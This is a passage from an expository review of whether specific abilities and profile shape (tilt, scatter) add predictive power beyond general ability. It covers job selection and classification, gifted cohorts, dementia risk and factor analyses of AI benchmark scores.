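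Lang and colleagues' percentages are lower than 38, and an imperfect measure of g would lower the figure further. Their result is therefore hard to treat as evidence that specific abilities account for most of the prediction. It also doesn't show how much better an employer's predictions would be with the specific scores than without them.

### When g sits above specific abilities, and when it sits beside them

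The choice between these methods partly reflects a disagreement about what g is. In the higher-order model, specific abilities correlate only because g affects all of them, so whatever they share belongs to g, and it makes sense to enter g first.

In the bifactor model, which researchers on job performance usually call the nested-factors model, g is on the same level as the specific abilities. It differs from them only in breadth, because it affects every test and each of them affects a few. If g doesn't cause the specific abilities, there is no obvious reason to credit g with all the variance they share with it. Supporters of relative importance analysis use this argument.

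However, the verdict changes when researchers let the scores for g and the specific abilities correlate and then split the overlap, which they might justify with an account such as mutualism, which does not treat g as a cause. Using the nested model alone doesn't change the verdict. Researchers usually fit that model with g and the specific abilities uncorrelated, which leaves no shared variance to divide. Wee points out that this version is mathematically equivalent to a higher-order model with some extra constraints.

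Wee analysed one set of school data with two methods. About 220 pupils had taken spatial, verbal and numerical tests and had grades in mathematics, German, English and sport. In a model with uncorrelated factors, g correlated 0.66 with general academic performance, explaining 44 per cent of the variance, and no specific ability added a significant amount. In a relative weights analysis, which divides the explained variance among the predictors, verbal reasoning accounted for 41 per cent of the explained variance in average grades and g for 20 per cent, though that difference was not statistically significant. The g score in this analysis came from the same 60 questions as the three specific scores, so the method was dividing the explained variance between an overall score and its parts.

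The same reversal appears in research on careers. Lang and Kell (2019), in *General mental ability and specific abilities*, examined pay, income and job prestige. General ability accounted for most of the explained variance in almost every analysis in which it was entered first, but specific abilities accounted for most of it in the relative importance analyses.

Percentages of credit can also make very weak predictions look strong. In Wee's data, verbal reasoning got 55 per cent of the credit for predicting grades in sport, but all the tests together explained only 1.1 per cent of the variance in those grades.

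### A meta-analysis with much larger gains

Among analyses that enter g first, Nye, Ma and Wee (2022), in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, present the biggest challenge to "not much more than g". They argued that earlier studies had mostly tested abilities that correlate very highly with g, such as verbal and quantitative ability, which left little room for specific abilities to add anything. They gathered 896 correlations from 164 studies conducted since 1990. They had enough data on six specific abilities: fluid reasoning, general knowledge (here, knowledge of specialised subjects), visual processing, processing speed, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing.

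Beyond g, these six abilities explained a further 16 per cent of the variance in how well people did their main tasks, 33 per cent in training performance, and 9 per cent in "citizenship" (helpful behaviour beyond the formal job). The gain for training is more than ten times the figure Wee gives for the earlier research.

The weight of −1.08 for g in the full regression for training suggests that something is wrong. Taken literally, it means that if two trainees had the same six specific scores, the one with higher general ability would do much worse. Nye and colleagues attribute the negative weight to the high correlations among the predictors. Ridge regression, a method designed for that problem, moved it to about zero.

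High correlations make weights unstable, but the way the researchers assembled the data probably matters too. When a study had calculated its general score from the same battery as its specific scores, they left out the general score. The figures for g therefore come largely from different tests, workers and jobs than the figures for specific abilities. In the combined table, g correlates 0.34 with training performance, while general knowledge correlates about 0.45. Differences between the studies could explain some of that gap.

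Their published weights and correlations make it possible to rebuild the regression in stages:

| Predictors | Task performance explained | Training performance explained |
|---|---|---|
| General ability score alone | 4% | 12% |
| Plain average of the six specific abilities | 10% | 28% |
| Best weighting of the six | 15% | 35% |
| Best weighting of the six, plus general ability with a negative weight | 20% | 45% |

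For training, about half of the 33-point gain comes from replacing the general ability score with a plain average of the six abilities. That average is also an overall score, so this part of the gain does not reflect anyone's pattern of strengths. Another 10 points depend on the implausible negative weight. Only the gain from replacing the plain average with the best weighting measures what the pattern adds, and that gain is 5 points for task performance and 7 for training.

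Nye and colleagues also estimated g as what the six abilities have in common. This version of g correlated 0.57 with training performance, explaining 32 per cent of the variance. The full model explained 37 per cent, so specific abilities again added about 5 percentage points. The meta-analysis therefore provides good support for giving applicants a broader set of tests, as Nye and colleagues recommend, but much weaker support for interpreting profiles. An increment of 5 to 7 percentage points is close to the median of 6 per cent in the school regressions.

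Nye and colleagues also object that the first principal component in Ree's studies mixes what the subtests share with what is unique to each, so it attributes to g some of the prediction that comes from specific abilities. This is a fair objection to calling the component g. It matters less for prediction, because the component is still an overall score and the other nine components contain the rest of the information in the battery.

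Their complaint about narrow tests is true of later versions of the ASVAB. But when Ree and Earles did their research, the battery still included two speed tests, which the forces have since dropped, and tests of knowledge about electronics and cars. Speed and specialised knowledge, the abilities that added most to prediction in the meta-analysis, added little in the Air Force.

### Narrow abilities for narrow outcomes

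Overall job performance may be too broad an outcome to show what specific abilities can predict. Werner Wittmann and Heinz-Martin Süß argued that a predictor works best when it matches the outcome in breadth, an idea they called Brunswik symmetry after the psychologist Egon Brunswik.

A hypothetical job with ten tasks shows why this should be so. On each task, g explains 25 per cent of the variance in performance, a specific ability needed only for that task explains 9 per cent, and chance and other influences explain the rest. When a supervisor adds up performance on all ten, the effects of g accumulate because it contributes to every task, while the specific abilities and errors largely cancel out. g then explains 77 per cent of the variance in the total, and each specific ability explains 0.3 per cent. An annual appraisal of overall performance can therefore fail to detect a specific ability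 that matters a good deal for one task.

Some studies of particular jobs find larger effects. Michael Mount and colleagues reported in 2008 that perceptual speed and accuracy improved predictions for warehouse workers. In 2014, Daniel Stanhope and Eric Surface reported that no subtest of the ASVAB predicted training results beyond g for military personnel learning foreign languages, but a separate test of aptitude for the sounds of language did. In a 2020 study of Navy pilots by Nye and others, tests in which candidates carried out tasks added 8 to 10 per cent to the explained variance in training. Those tests also measured physical coordination, so the gain isn't purely cognitive.

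Broader checks have been less encouraging. In 2009 Kevin Murphy and colleagues compared different combinations of ASVAB subtests and found that combinations with quite different content could predict about equally well. This is because the tests correlate positively with one another, which is also why reweighting a battery seldom changes how children rank. Nye and colleagues used an official American database of occupations to code whether each ability was among a job's three most important requirements. Matching raised the correlation with performance by a non-significant 0.02. Wee found no benefit from matching in school grades either.

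Nye and colleagues matched abilities to jobs but still used broad outcomes, which weakens their test of matching. They suggest that a narrower outcome, such as performance on the quantitative tasks within a job, might have given a different answer, but too few studies had measured one. How researchers measure the outcome also matters. General ability correlated 0.23 with supervisors' ratings of task performance and 0.37 with objective measures such as sales, a larger difference than most of those between abilities in the same analysis.

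An employer could have a reason to use specific scores even when they barely improve prediction. If several weightings of the tests predict performance almost equally well, the employer can choose among them on other grounds. Serena Wee and others showed in 2014 that some weightings would lead to more job offers for minority applicants with little or no loss in expected performance.

### Selection and classification

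The studies described so far all concern selection, which means choosing the best people for a job and turning others away. An army must also assign the recruits it has accepted to many different jobs, a task psychologists call classification. A profile may be more useful for classification than for selection, because classification depends on how well each person would do in one job compared with another.

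Suppose an employer has two workers and two jobs, and can predict what each worker would produce:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Loss from moving to job 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Worker B | 11 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose worker A would score 12 points at job 1 and 10 at job 2, and worker B would score 11 and 6. A is better at both jobs and is best at job 1, but the employer gains by giving A job 2 and B job 1. The total is then 21 points, compared with 18 the other way round, because moving A from job 1 to job 2 loses 2 points and moving B from job 2 to job 1 gains 5. Economists call this comparative advantage. If A became five points better at both jobs, both totals would rise by five and the best assignment would be the same.

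The example depends on a point being worth the same to the employer in both jobs. If a point in job 1 were worth five times as much as a point in job 2, A should stay in job 1.

The employer also may not need a profile. Worker A leads worker B by one point in job 1 and by four in job 2, which could happen just because A has more general ability and job 2 demands more of it. The employer could then find the best assignment using one overall score per worker, by giving the abler people the jobs where ability makes the most difference. A profile is necessary only when people with the same overall score would do best in different jobs.

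### What Brogden found

Hubert Brogden, a psychologist who worked for the US Army, showed in the 1950s that classification could produce worthwhile gains even when predictions for different jobs are very similar. Suppose the employer predicts each person's performance in every job and gives each person the job with the highest prediction. In the simplest case, the average gain over random assignment, in standard deviations of performance, is

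gain = R × √(1 − r) × f(m)

R is the correlation between predicted and actual performance, which is the same for every job, and r is the correlation between the predictions for any two jobs. The last term, f(m), is the average value of the largest of m random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for two jobs and 1.49 for nine.

The gain is surprisingly large because it depends on the square root of one minus the correlation between the predictions. If R is 0.6, the predictions correlate 0.95 and there are nine jobs, the gain is 0.6 × √0.05 × 1.49, or 0.20 standard deviations. Classification achieves this without rejecting anyone, while an employer using equally accurate predictions for selection would have to reject about the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants to gain as much.

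The formula also connects this gain with incremental validity. In the example, the equation for each job explains 36 per cent of the variance in performance. The part of the prediction common to all nine jobs accounts for 34.2 per cent, and the part specific to one job adds 1.8 per cent. Ree and colleagues concluded from increments of about this size that specific abilities hardly mattered. They were right about selection, since an extra 1.8 per cent barely changes who gets hired. The gain from classification, however, depends on R × √(1 − r), which is the square root of that increment (√0.018 ≈ 0.13), and on having nine jobs to choose from.

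An increment as small as 2 per cent is therefore not a reason to dismiss profiles. But it helps to assign people to jobs only if different abilities matter in different jobs. If verbal ability improved performance by the same amount in every job, it could add 2 per cent to each prediction without helping to decide which job anyone should do.

### The case for classification in the US Army, and its critics

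From the late 1980s, Joseph Zeidner and Cecil Johnson built on Brogden's work in a programme called differential assignment theory. They argued that the Army had chosen tests mainly for how well they predicted performance in general, which favours tests that measure g, and should also have considered how well the tests distinguished between jobs. In simulations based on Army data, they calculated a separate equation for each family of jobs and assigned recruits to maximise total predicted performance. This raised average predicted performance well above what the Army's existing combinations of subtests achieved.

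The main objection is that the differences between those equations may not be real. Schmidt and Hunter (2004), in *General mental ability in the world of work*, presented evidence that combinations of aptitudes tailored to individual jobs do not predict performance better than general ability alone. An assignment program bases its choices on all the differences between the equations, including any that arose by chance in the sample used to estimate the weights. If half of the variance in the job-specific predictions in the example were due to chance, the predicted gain would be 0.20 standard deviations, but the true gain would be 0.10.

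Zeidner and Johnson knew about this problem and used separate samples to estimate the weights and to evaluate the assignments. That answers the simplest form of the objection, but it doesn't show that weights estimated from one generation of recruits, using one measure of performance, will hold for the next generation or for other measures.

Real armies also have less freedom to assign people than a simulation does. Training courses have fixed starting dates and a limited number of places, recruits have preferences and sometimes contracts that promise them a particular job, and a few jobs have medical requirements. Each constraint reduces the number of jobs the program can assign a recruit to. With two possible jobs instead of nine, the gain in the example falls from 0.20 to 0.08. Someone must also decide how much good performance matters in each job, since a small improvement among air traffic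 controllers may matter more than a large one among clerks.

The simulations measure gains in predicted performance, and recruits' actual performance might not improve as much. An army could test this by randomly dividing its recruits into two groups, assigning one to jobs using full profiles and the other using overall scores alone, and comparing their work a year or two later. The jobs, quotas and rules about preferences would be the same for both groups. Detecting a gain of 0.1 standard deviations with 80 per cent probability would take about 3,100 recruits, which is a small number for an army.

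## Long-term studies of gifted adolescents and older adults

Unlike army recruits, who are assigned to jobs, most people choose their own field of work. Someone who could become either an engineer or a historian has reason to compare their own abilities, so a profile may be better at predicting which career someone chooses than how well they do in it. The best-known evidence comes from American children who scored exceptionally well on a university entrance test by the age of 13, and whom researchers have followed into middle age. Other researchers have followed older people, in whom scatter, the overall unevenness of a person's scores, may be an early sign of dementia.

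### Thirteen-year-olds who took the SAT

The psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971, mainly to find and develop scientific talent, and its five cohorts have more than 5,000 members in all (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006, *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*). The study recorded verbal as well as mathematical ability from early on, and later added spatial ability.

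The children took the mathematical and verbal parts of the SAT, a test that American universities use to select applicants aged 17 or 18. A hard test matters because very able children get nearly everything right on tests meant for their own age. A child who is far better at mathematics than at language then seems equally good at both, and the child's profile looks flat.

David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow, who direct the study, review its results in *Intellectual Precocity* (2021). In one analysis, they ranked more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 per cent for their age, by the sum of their two SAT scores and divided them into quarters. More than 25 years later, the top quarter had clearly outdone the bottom quarter on measures such as doctorates, patents and high incomes. Elevation therefore still predicted achievement among people who had all scored extremely well.

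In 2007, Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow reported on 2,409 members of the study, again after more than 25 years. They described each person by the sum of their SAT scores and by their mathematical score minus their verbal score, a kind of difference psychologists call a tilt. According to the summary in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, the sum predicted how much people achieved, while tilt mattered for the kind of achievement. Those with a mathematical tilt were more likely to work in science or hold patents, and those with a verbal tilt were more likely to work in the humanities or publish novels.

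The same pattern appears among even more able children. Lubinski and Benbow describe 320 members of the study and 259 people from a separate talent search at Duke University, all of whom scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning by age 13. Over the next three decades, 44 per cent of the first group and 37 per cent of the second earned doctorates, compared with under 2 per cent of Americans. In both groups, those who produced literary work tended to have been relatively stronger in verbal reasoning, and those who produced scientific work relatively stronger in mathematics.

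### What spatial ability added

In the late 1970s, 563 of the children also took tests of spatial ability designed for pupils in their last year of school. Researchers asked them about their education and work at 18, 23 and 33. Thirty-five years after the first tests, when the participants were about 48, Harrison Kell and colleagues looked for the participants' patents and publications. They published the results in 2013.

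By then 160 of the 563 had a patent or a refereed publication. Kell and colleagues put each of them in one of four categories:

| Achievement by about age 48 | People |
|---|---|
| Publication in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 65 |
| Publication in biology or medicine | 35 |
| Patent, without a publication | 33 |
| Publication in the arts, humanities, law or social sciences | 27 |

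They used discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that best separate groups. The two SAT scores explained 10.5 per cent of the variance among the four categories, and spatial ability added 7.5 percentage points, for a total of 18 per cent. (The abstract of the original paper, *Creativity and technical innovation* (2013), gives 10.8 per cent for the SAT.) People who held patents had been stronger in spatial than in verbal ability, and the reverse was true of people who published in the humanities. Those who published in the physical sciences and engineering tended to be high in mathematical, verbal and spatial ability.

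An increment of 7.5 points over 35 years is impressive, though some of it is probably due to chance. On the usual definition of explained variance, an irrelevant score would add about two points in a group of 160. The comparison with the SAT also favours spatial ability. Because the children had already qualified on the SAT, their SAT scores varied less than other children's, while their spatial scores still varied widely.

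The analysis also leaves out the 403 people with neither a patent nor a publication. It shows that spatial ability helps separate inventors from historians, but it does not test whether spatial ability helps predict who will invent or publish anything.

### How much people achieve, and in which field

A sample of ordinary people is more useful for testing how well tilt predicts success in general. *What's in a tilt?* (Ganzach, Sorjonen and Pazy, 2025) used two representative surveys of young Americans, one of people born between 1957 and 1964 and the other of people born between 1980 and 1984. Participants took the military's ASVAB test battery at about 17 or 18. The study compared their scores with their years of education and hourly pay in 2020 or 2021, about four decades later for the older cohort.

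They defined the overall score as mathematical plus verbal ability and tilt as mathematical minus verbal ability. If the two abilities have the same variance, their sum and difference are uncorrelated, so the order in which they enter a regression makes no difference. Squaring the published correlations gives the variance each explains:

| Outcome | Overall score | Tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Education, older cohort | 37.3% | 0.2% |
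| Pay, older cohort | 16.5% | 0.6% |
| Education, younger cohort | 29.9% | 0.1% |
| Pay, younger cohort | 13.5% | 0.4% |

A tilt towards mathematics went with slightly higher pay, but it explained less than one twenty-fifth as much of the variance in pay as the overall score did. Measurement error in tilt cannot account for much of this gap, because even if half the variance in tilt were error, correcting for it would only double the small percentages of variance that tilt explains.

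These figures measure how far people got in education and pay, whereas those from the gifted cohort measure which field they chose. Mathematical and verbal strength both help with education and pay. But mathematical strength makes someone more likely to choose engineering over history, and verbal strength makes them less likely to. A profile can therefore improve a prediction of someone's field much more than a prediction of their success.

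### Whether tilt is anything more than its two parts

Tilt may sound like a third characteristic of a person, alongside mathematical and verbal ability. Ganzach and colleagues show that it is not. With M for mathematical ability, V for verbal ability and b₁ and b₂ for the weights of the overall score and tilt, a prediction from both can be rearranged:

b₁(M + V) + b₂(M − V) = (b₁ + b₂)M + (b₁ − b₂)V

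In the older cohort, after adjusting for age, sex and parents' education, a regression predicting education gave weights of 0.27 for the overall score and 0.11 for tilt. Using the two abilities separately gave weights of 0.38 for mathematics (0.27 + 0.11) and 0.16 for verbal ability (0.27 − 0.11). The two regressions make identical predictions. As with longer profiles, tilt improves on prediction from the overall score only if the best weights for the two abilities differ.

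In *Spurious Correlations in Research on Ability Tilt* (2022), Kimmo Sorjonen and others make the harsher criticism that correlations between tilt and the abilities it is calculated from are spurious. If mathematical and verbal scores correlate at 0.5, the mathematical score minus the verbal score must also correlate at 0.5 with the mathematical score, because the difference includes that score. Even with two columns of unrelated random numbers, the difference would correlate at 0.71 with the first column.

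Defenders of tilt replied that adding it to one of its component scores improves prediction. Sorjonen, Melin and Nilsonne (2025), in *Still spurious*, answer that the component scores explain this improvement too. If a regression already contains the mathematical score (M), adding tilt (M − V) improves its accuracy exactly as much as adding the verbal score (V), because V can be calculated from M and M − V. The improvement therefore shows only that verbal ability also helps predict the outcome.

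This criticism refutes the idea that tilt is a separate trait, but it leaves the case for using profiles mostly intact. A careers adviser who knows only the sum of a girl's SAT scores cannot tell whether she is stronger in mathematics. The two separate scores show this, and subtracting one from the other is a convenient way to state it. Ganzach and colleagues call most findings about tilt trivial for another reason, that mathematical ability obviously resembles scientific work more than verbal ability does. That is a fair point about theory, but an obvious prediction can still be useful, and few people would have guessed how much spatial scores at 13 would add.

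### Whether interests do the work

Children who love mathematics probably practise it more, so a tilt toward mathematics at 13 may partly reflect their interest in it. The same interest may later lead them into engineering, whether or not their mathematical advantage is large.

Lubinski and Benbow describe a 1999 study in which gifted 13-year-olds took the SAT and completed a questionnaire about their values. The researchers used the results to predict whether the children's university degrees ten years later were in science, the humanities or something else. Adding either measure improved predictions made from the other alone. The same combinations of scores also distinguished people's occupations after 20 years and, among 677 participants, the fields in which some had become eminent after 35 years.

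Tilt therefore reflects more than what that questionnaire measured. But a single questionnaire at age 13 measures a child's interests imperfectly, and a better one might leave less for ability to explain. The later studies do not help separate the two influences because they predict outcomes from ability and values combined.

A comparison that began in 1992 covered 714 students at leading American graduate schools of science and engineering and 756 people whom talent searches had picked as adolescents for mathematical ability alone. The graduate students of both sexes, and the men from the talent searches, tended to be stronger in mathematics than in verbal reasoning and to have strong scientific interests. The women from the talent searches were about equally good at mathematics and verbal reasoning and had broader interests, and fewer of them concentrated on science. Because abilities and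 interests were so closely linked, this comparison cannot show whether the women's flat profiles or their broad interests led them towards other fields.

Within science, interests and effort also helped to predict who went furthest. The graduate students who had become leaders in their fields by age 50 had been more interested in science, less interested in other subjects and more willing to work long hours.

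### What selecting the ablest does to the result

Studying only top scorers makes shape look more important relative to elevation. This effect, called range restriction, occurs because top scorers differ less in elevation than people in general do.

Suppose mathematical and verbal scores each follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and correlate 0.7. The variance of their sum is 3.4 and that of their difference is 0.6. If a study admits only people in the top 1 per cent on the sum, the variance of the sum falls to about 0.33, while the variance of the difference stays at 0.6. The participants therefore vary more in tilt (the difference) than in overall ability (the sum).

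Suppose that the sum, which measures overall ability, explains 30 per cent of the variance in some outcome in the whole population, and tilt explains 2 per cent. In the selected group, the sum would explain 4.0 per cent and tilt 2.7 per cent. Tilt would explain a fifteenth as much variance as the sum in the whole population but about two-thirds as much in the selected group, even though abilities affect the outcome in the same way in both.

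Selecting people for a high score on either test further exaggerates the shape of their profiles. In these bell curves, children in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics average 4.0 standard deviations above the mean in mathematics but only 2.8 in verbal ability. Such a group contains many lopsided profiles because of how its members were selected. Real differences in shape may add to this effect. *Tilt Increases at Higher Ability Levels*, a conference poster by Coyle, Minnigh and colleagues (2025), reported that tilts in both directions were larger among people with higher general intelligence. Ganzach and colleagues also found that a mathematical tilt was associated with more education mainly among abler people, but allowing for this raised the explained variance only from 40.9 to 41.6 per cent.

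Range restriction cannot create a link between tilt and field, and the link also appears in people not selected for ability. Project Talent tested a random sample of American high-school pupils in the 1960s. *Measuring Spatial Ability for Talent Identification, Educational Assessment, and Support* reports that those who were stronger in spatial than verbal ability tended to choose science and engineering, while those with the opposite pattern tended to choose education, the humanities and social sciences. It also reports that 45 per cent of those who later held doctorates in science or engineering had been in the top 4 per cent on spatial ability. That figure is weaker evidence about profile shape, because people who earn such doctorates tend to score highly on every test.

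The finding about fields also holds for ordinary pupils, but the relative importance of elevation and shape in the gifted cohort does not. For a school that wants to know which pupils will go furthest, the surveys of ordinary young people are a better guide, and in those surveys the overall score accounted for nearly all of the predictive power.

### Uneven scores in old age

Scatter had added nothing to predictions of schoolchildren's achievement. Roee Holtzer and colleagues tested it in the Einstein Aging Study, which follows people aged 70 and over in the Bronx, New York. In 2008 they reported on 897 people who did not have dementia when they took tests of memory, speed in matching symbols to digits, and vocabulary. The researchers measured scatter as the standard deviation of each person's three scores.

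Over an average of 3.3 years, 61 people developed dementia. Twenty-six of them were in the quarter with the most uneven scores, about 12 per cent of that quarter. Alzforum's news report on the study, *Keeping It Personal*, notes that only three of the 225 people in the most even quarter developed dementia.

The researchers expressed the risk as a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which people develop a disease. A one-point difference in scatter was associated with a hazard ratio of 3.93. After they controlled for the level of all three scores, which also controls for their average, the ratio fell to 2.10 and was only just statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval 1.04 to 4.23).

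Holtzer explained to Alzforum that dementia usually harms memory early, while other abilities hold up for longer. Suppose a woman once scored 55 on all three tests, on a scale where the average for her age is 50 and the standard deviation is 10. Early disease then lowers her memory score to 43. Her average is now 51, still slightly above normal, and about a quarter of healthy people her age score that low on memory. A doctor wouldn't worry about either number. But the standard deviation of her scores has risen from 0 to 6.9, because her vocabulary score still roughly reflects her earlier ability.

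David Rapaport had used vocabulary as a baseline in the same way in the 1940s. His assumption that illness spares vocabulary held up poorly for schizophrenia, but it fits early Alzheimer's disease much better. In old age, a single disease lowers the same kinds of scores in many people. Uneven profiles in children have no such common cause. One child may always have been good with words, another may dislike timed tests, and a third may have been tired that afternoon.

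Scatter is still a crude way to detect that dip, because it ignores direction. A healthy man who scores 55 for memory, 55 for speed and 67 for vocabulary also has a standard deviation of 6.9. The gap between memory and vocabulary doesn't distinguish him from the woman whose memory fell to 43 unless one also knows how large his vocabulary has always been. A low memory score would at least be some evidence of a decline.

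Holtzer's control for the three scores is also incomplete, because it assumes that each point lost on memory multiplies the risk of dementia by the same amount. If the risk climbs more steeply once memory is very poor, scatter will appear to improve the prediction, since people with very poor memories and normal vocabularies have the most uneven scores. Ruling this out would require a model in which the effect of each lost point can change with the memory score.

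### Replications and failures

Most later studies have found that people with uneven scores have a higher risk of dementia, but the studies differ on how much of that risk a memory test would have revealed anyway. *Intraindividual Variability in Domain-Specific Cognition and Risk of Mild Cognitive Impairment* reports that people with more uneven abilities had 3.6 to 4.4 times the risk of probable dementia. The researchers made several adjustments for average ability, but only the one for verbal memory weakened this link. This fits Holtzer's explanation and suggests that unevenness is partly an indirect measure of poor memory.

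Terao, Erani and colleagues (2026) conducted a far larger study than Holtzer's, *Global and domain-specific cognitive intraindividual variability associations with neurodegenerative diagnoses*. They followed 20,715 Americans with an average age of 71, all free of cognitive impairment at their first visit, for an average of 4.6 years. In that time 3,077 developed dementia or mild cognitive impairment, a milder decline that often precedes it. The risk was 3.8 times as high in the third of participants with the most uneven scores as in the third with the most even scores. Unevenness within a single kind of ability predicted less well, with ratios of 2.9 for executive tests (such as planning and mental speed), 2.2 for language and 1.7 for memory.

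Holtzer controlled separately for average performance, but Terao and colleagues instead divided each person's standard deviation by that person's mean. Nguyen and Chang (2025), in *Intraindividual standard deviation vs. Coefficient of variation*, describe this ratio as scatter adjusted for average performance, and note that neither index is widely used in clinical practice because it is unclear which to choose. Dividing by the mean does not remove its influence. If two people both have a standard deviation of 8 but their means are 55 and 40, their ratios are 0.15 and 0.20. The person with the lower mean gets the higher ratio even though their scores are equally uneven, so some of the 3.8-fold risk is probably due to lower average scores.

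Some of the published ratios are also surprisingly high. Terao and colleagues say they converted each test to T-scores, which have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so a typical ratio should be about 0.2. The average was 0.17 for memory but 0.89 for all the tests together and 0.99 for the executive tests. Ratios that large look more like the result of mixing raw scores, such as seconds on one test and digits remembered on another. If raw scores were used, the index may partly measure how slowly people worked.

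The study's autopsies are better evidence that uneven scores can reflect disease. Among about 1,700 participants who died, on average eight years after the tests, those with higher ratios tended to have more of the protein tangles found in Alzheimer's disease. This association was modest, with each standard deviation increase in the ratio linked to about 16 per cent higher odds of being in a more severe category.

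People with Down syndrome have a very high risk of Alzheimer's disease at a relatively young age. In *Intraindividual cognitive variability predicts amyloid beta, tau PET, and dementia conversion*, uneven scores, or scatter, across their memory and executive tests predicted a later diagnosis of impairment or dementia with an odds ratio of 25. The confidence interval ran from 4 to 156, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Scatter explained 18.7 per cent of the variance in diagnosis, about half as much as age alone. Scatter among the memory tests was not a significant predictor, and after correction for multiple tests no measure of scatter predicted a substantial fall in cognitive scores.

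Scatter also had no significant correlation with signs of disease on brain scans in *Imaging the aging brain* (r = 0.16, p = 0.41). These figures imply a sample of only about 30 people. A study that small would miss a true correlation of 0.4 about four times in ten, so the result is weak evidence either way.

Terao and colleagues cite a review of 44 articles that found strong evidence for the predictive value of scatter, even after adjustment for average performance. That makes old age the best-supported case in which scatter predicts something that average performance does not. However, scatter is far from accurate enough to diagnose dementia. Flagging the quarter of Holtzer's participants with the most scatter would have identified 26 of the 61 people who developed dementia, along with about 200 who did not develop it during the study. Terao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows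 whether scatter predicts better than the usual cut-offs and screening tests, which already include direct measures of memory.

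## Factor analyses of AI benchmark scores

AI developers test their models on dozens of benchmarks, and a model that does well on one usually does well on the others. For each pair of benchmarks, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, correlated the rankings of the models tested on both. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. AI benchmarks therefore show a positive manifold like the one Spearman found among mental tests.

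Several research groups have used factor analysis to estimate how many abilities explain these correlations, and their published counts range from one factor to eight. If one general factor accounted for everything except chance error, the shape of a model's profile would be noise and could not predict anything.

### Telling a factor from chance

Researchers first standardise the scores so that each benchmark has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the models. They then extract principal components, the uncorrelated weighted sums that Ree and Earles used for the Air Force tests, in order of the variance each one captures. A component's eigenvalue is the variance it captures. With ten benchmarks the eigenvalues add up to 10, so a first eigenvalue of 7.5 means that the first component accounts for 75 per cent of the variance. The formula for elevation's share gives almost the same figure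 for ten benchmarks that correlate 0.72 with one another.

Even a table of random numbers can produce apparent factors, because some columns correlate by chance. In 1965 John Horn proposed parallel analysis to allow for this. The researcher generates many random tables the same size as the real one, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding one in the random tables. This threshold depends on the size of the table. For 4,395 models and 19 tests, the largest random eigenvalue is about 1.1, but for 60 models and 44 tests it is more than 3. An older rule, named after Henry Kaiser, keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. In a random table of 60 models and 44 tests, Kaiser's rule would keep about 18 factors.

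Parallel analysis has its own weakness when the rows are AI models. It compares the data with random tables whose rows are independent, but AI models from the same family are related. Fifty models from ten families carry less information than fifty unrelated ones, so the threshold calculated from the random tables is too low.

### One factor, three factors or eight

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first factor analysis of AI benchmark scores. It covered 29 language models and 27 tasks, and extracted three factors: comprehension, reasoning, and predicting the next word of a text. The factors correlated 0.22 to 0.51 with one another, so a general factor could explain part of what they share, as g does for the broad abilities in people. Models given extra training in following instructions tended to reason better but predict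 the next word less well. This may mean that training can raise one ability at the expense of another, but the statistical model fitted poorly, as one would expect with only 29 language models.

A year later David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. They tried to group the benchmarks into the broad abilities of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, on which the Woodcock-Johnson battery is based, but this grouping did not fit the data acceptably. A simpler structure fitted, with one narrower factor and a general factor that accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. They preferred to call the general factor "achievement", because the benchmarks seemed to measure acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

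Epoch AI's Capabilities Index relies on a general factor to combine 39 benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what that score leaves out. The first component accounted for about half the variance in the underlying data and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second was only slightly larger than random data would produce. It contrasted benchmarks of computer use and long tasks with benchmarks of video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

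The "Claudiness" component fits what people in the industry say about Anthropic's priorities, but it is weak evidence for a second ability. The ten models at its extremes come from two companies, so the contrast may mostly reflect a couple of business decisions and provide less evidence than ten independent observations would. Many models also lacked scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI filled each gap with the average score of the five most similar models, which can make related models look more alike than they are.

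*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports the clearest single-factor result. It used scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis retained one factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. Loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

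At the other extreme, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, analysed 60 models on 44 tasks and reported eight factors, including general language understanding, reading long documents, specialised knowledge, and social and ethical judgement. They chose the number of factors using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors explain 85 per cent of the variance, without comparing against random data. Some of the eight look fragile. For example, the task most closely tied to social and ethical judgement had a loading of 0.38, so the factor accounted for only 14 per cent of the variance on that task. The factors reappeared when Maimon and colleagues left out 30 per cent of the models at random, but each reduced sample was drawn from the same 60 models, so chance patterns in those models could reappear too.

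Their eight factors also do not rule out a general one, because the same correlations can support both descriptions. In this invented example, two coding benchmarks have identical loadings, and so do two mathematics benchmarks:

| | General factor | Coding versus mathematics | Coding ability | Mathematical ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding benchmarks | 0.70 | +0.50 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Mathematics benchmarks | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.85 |

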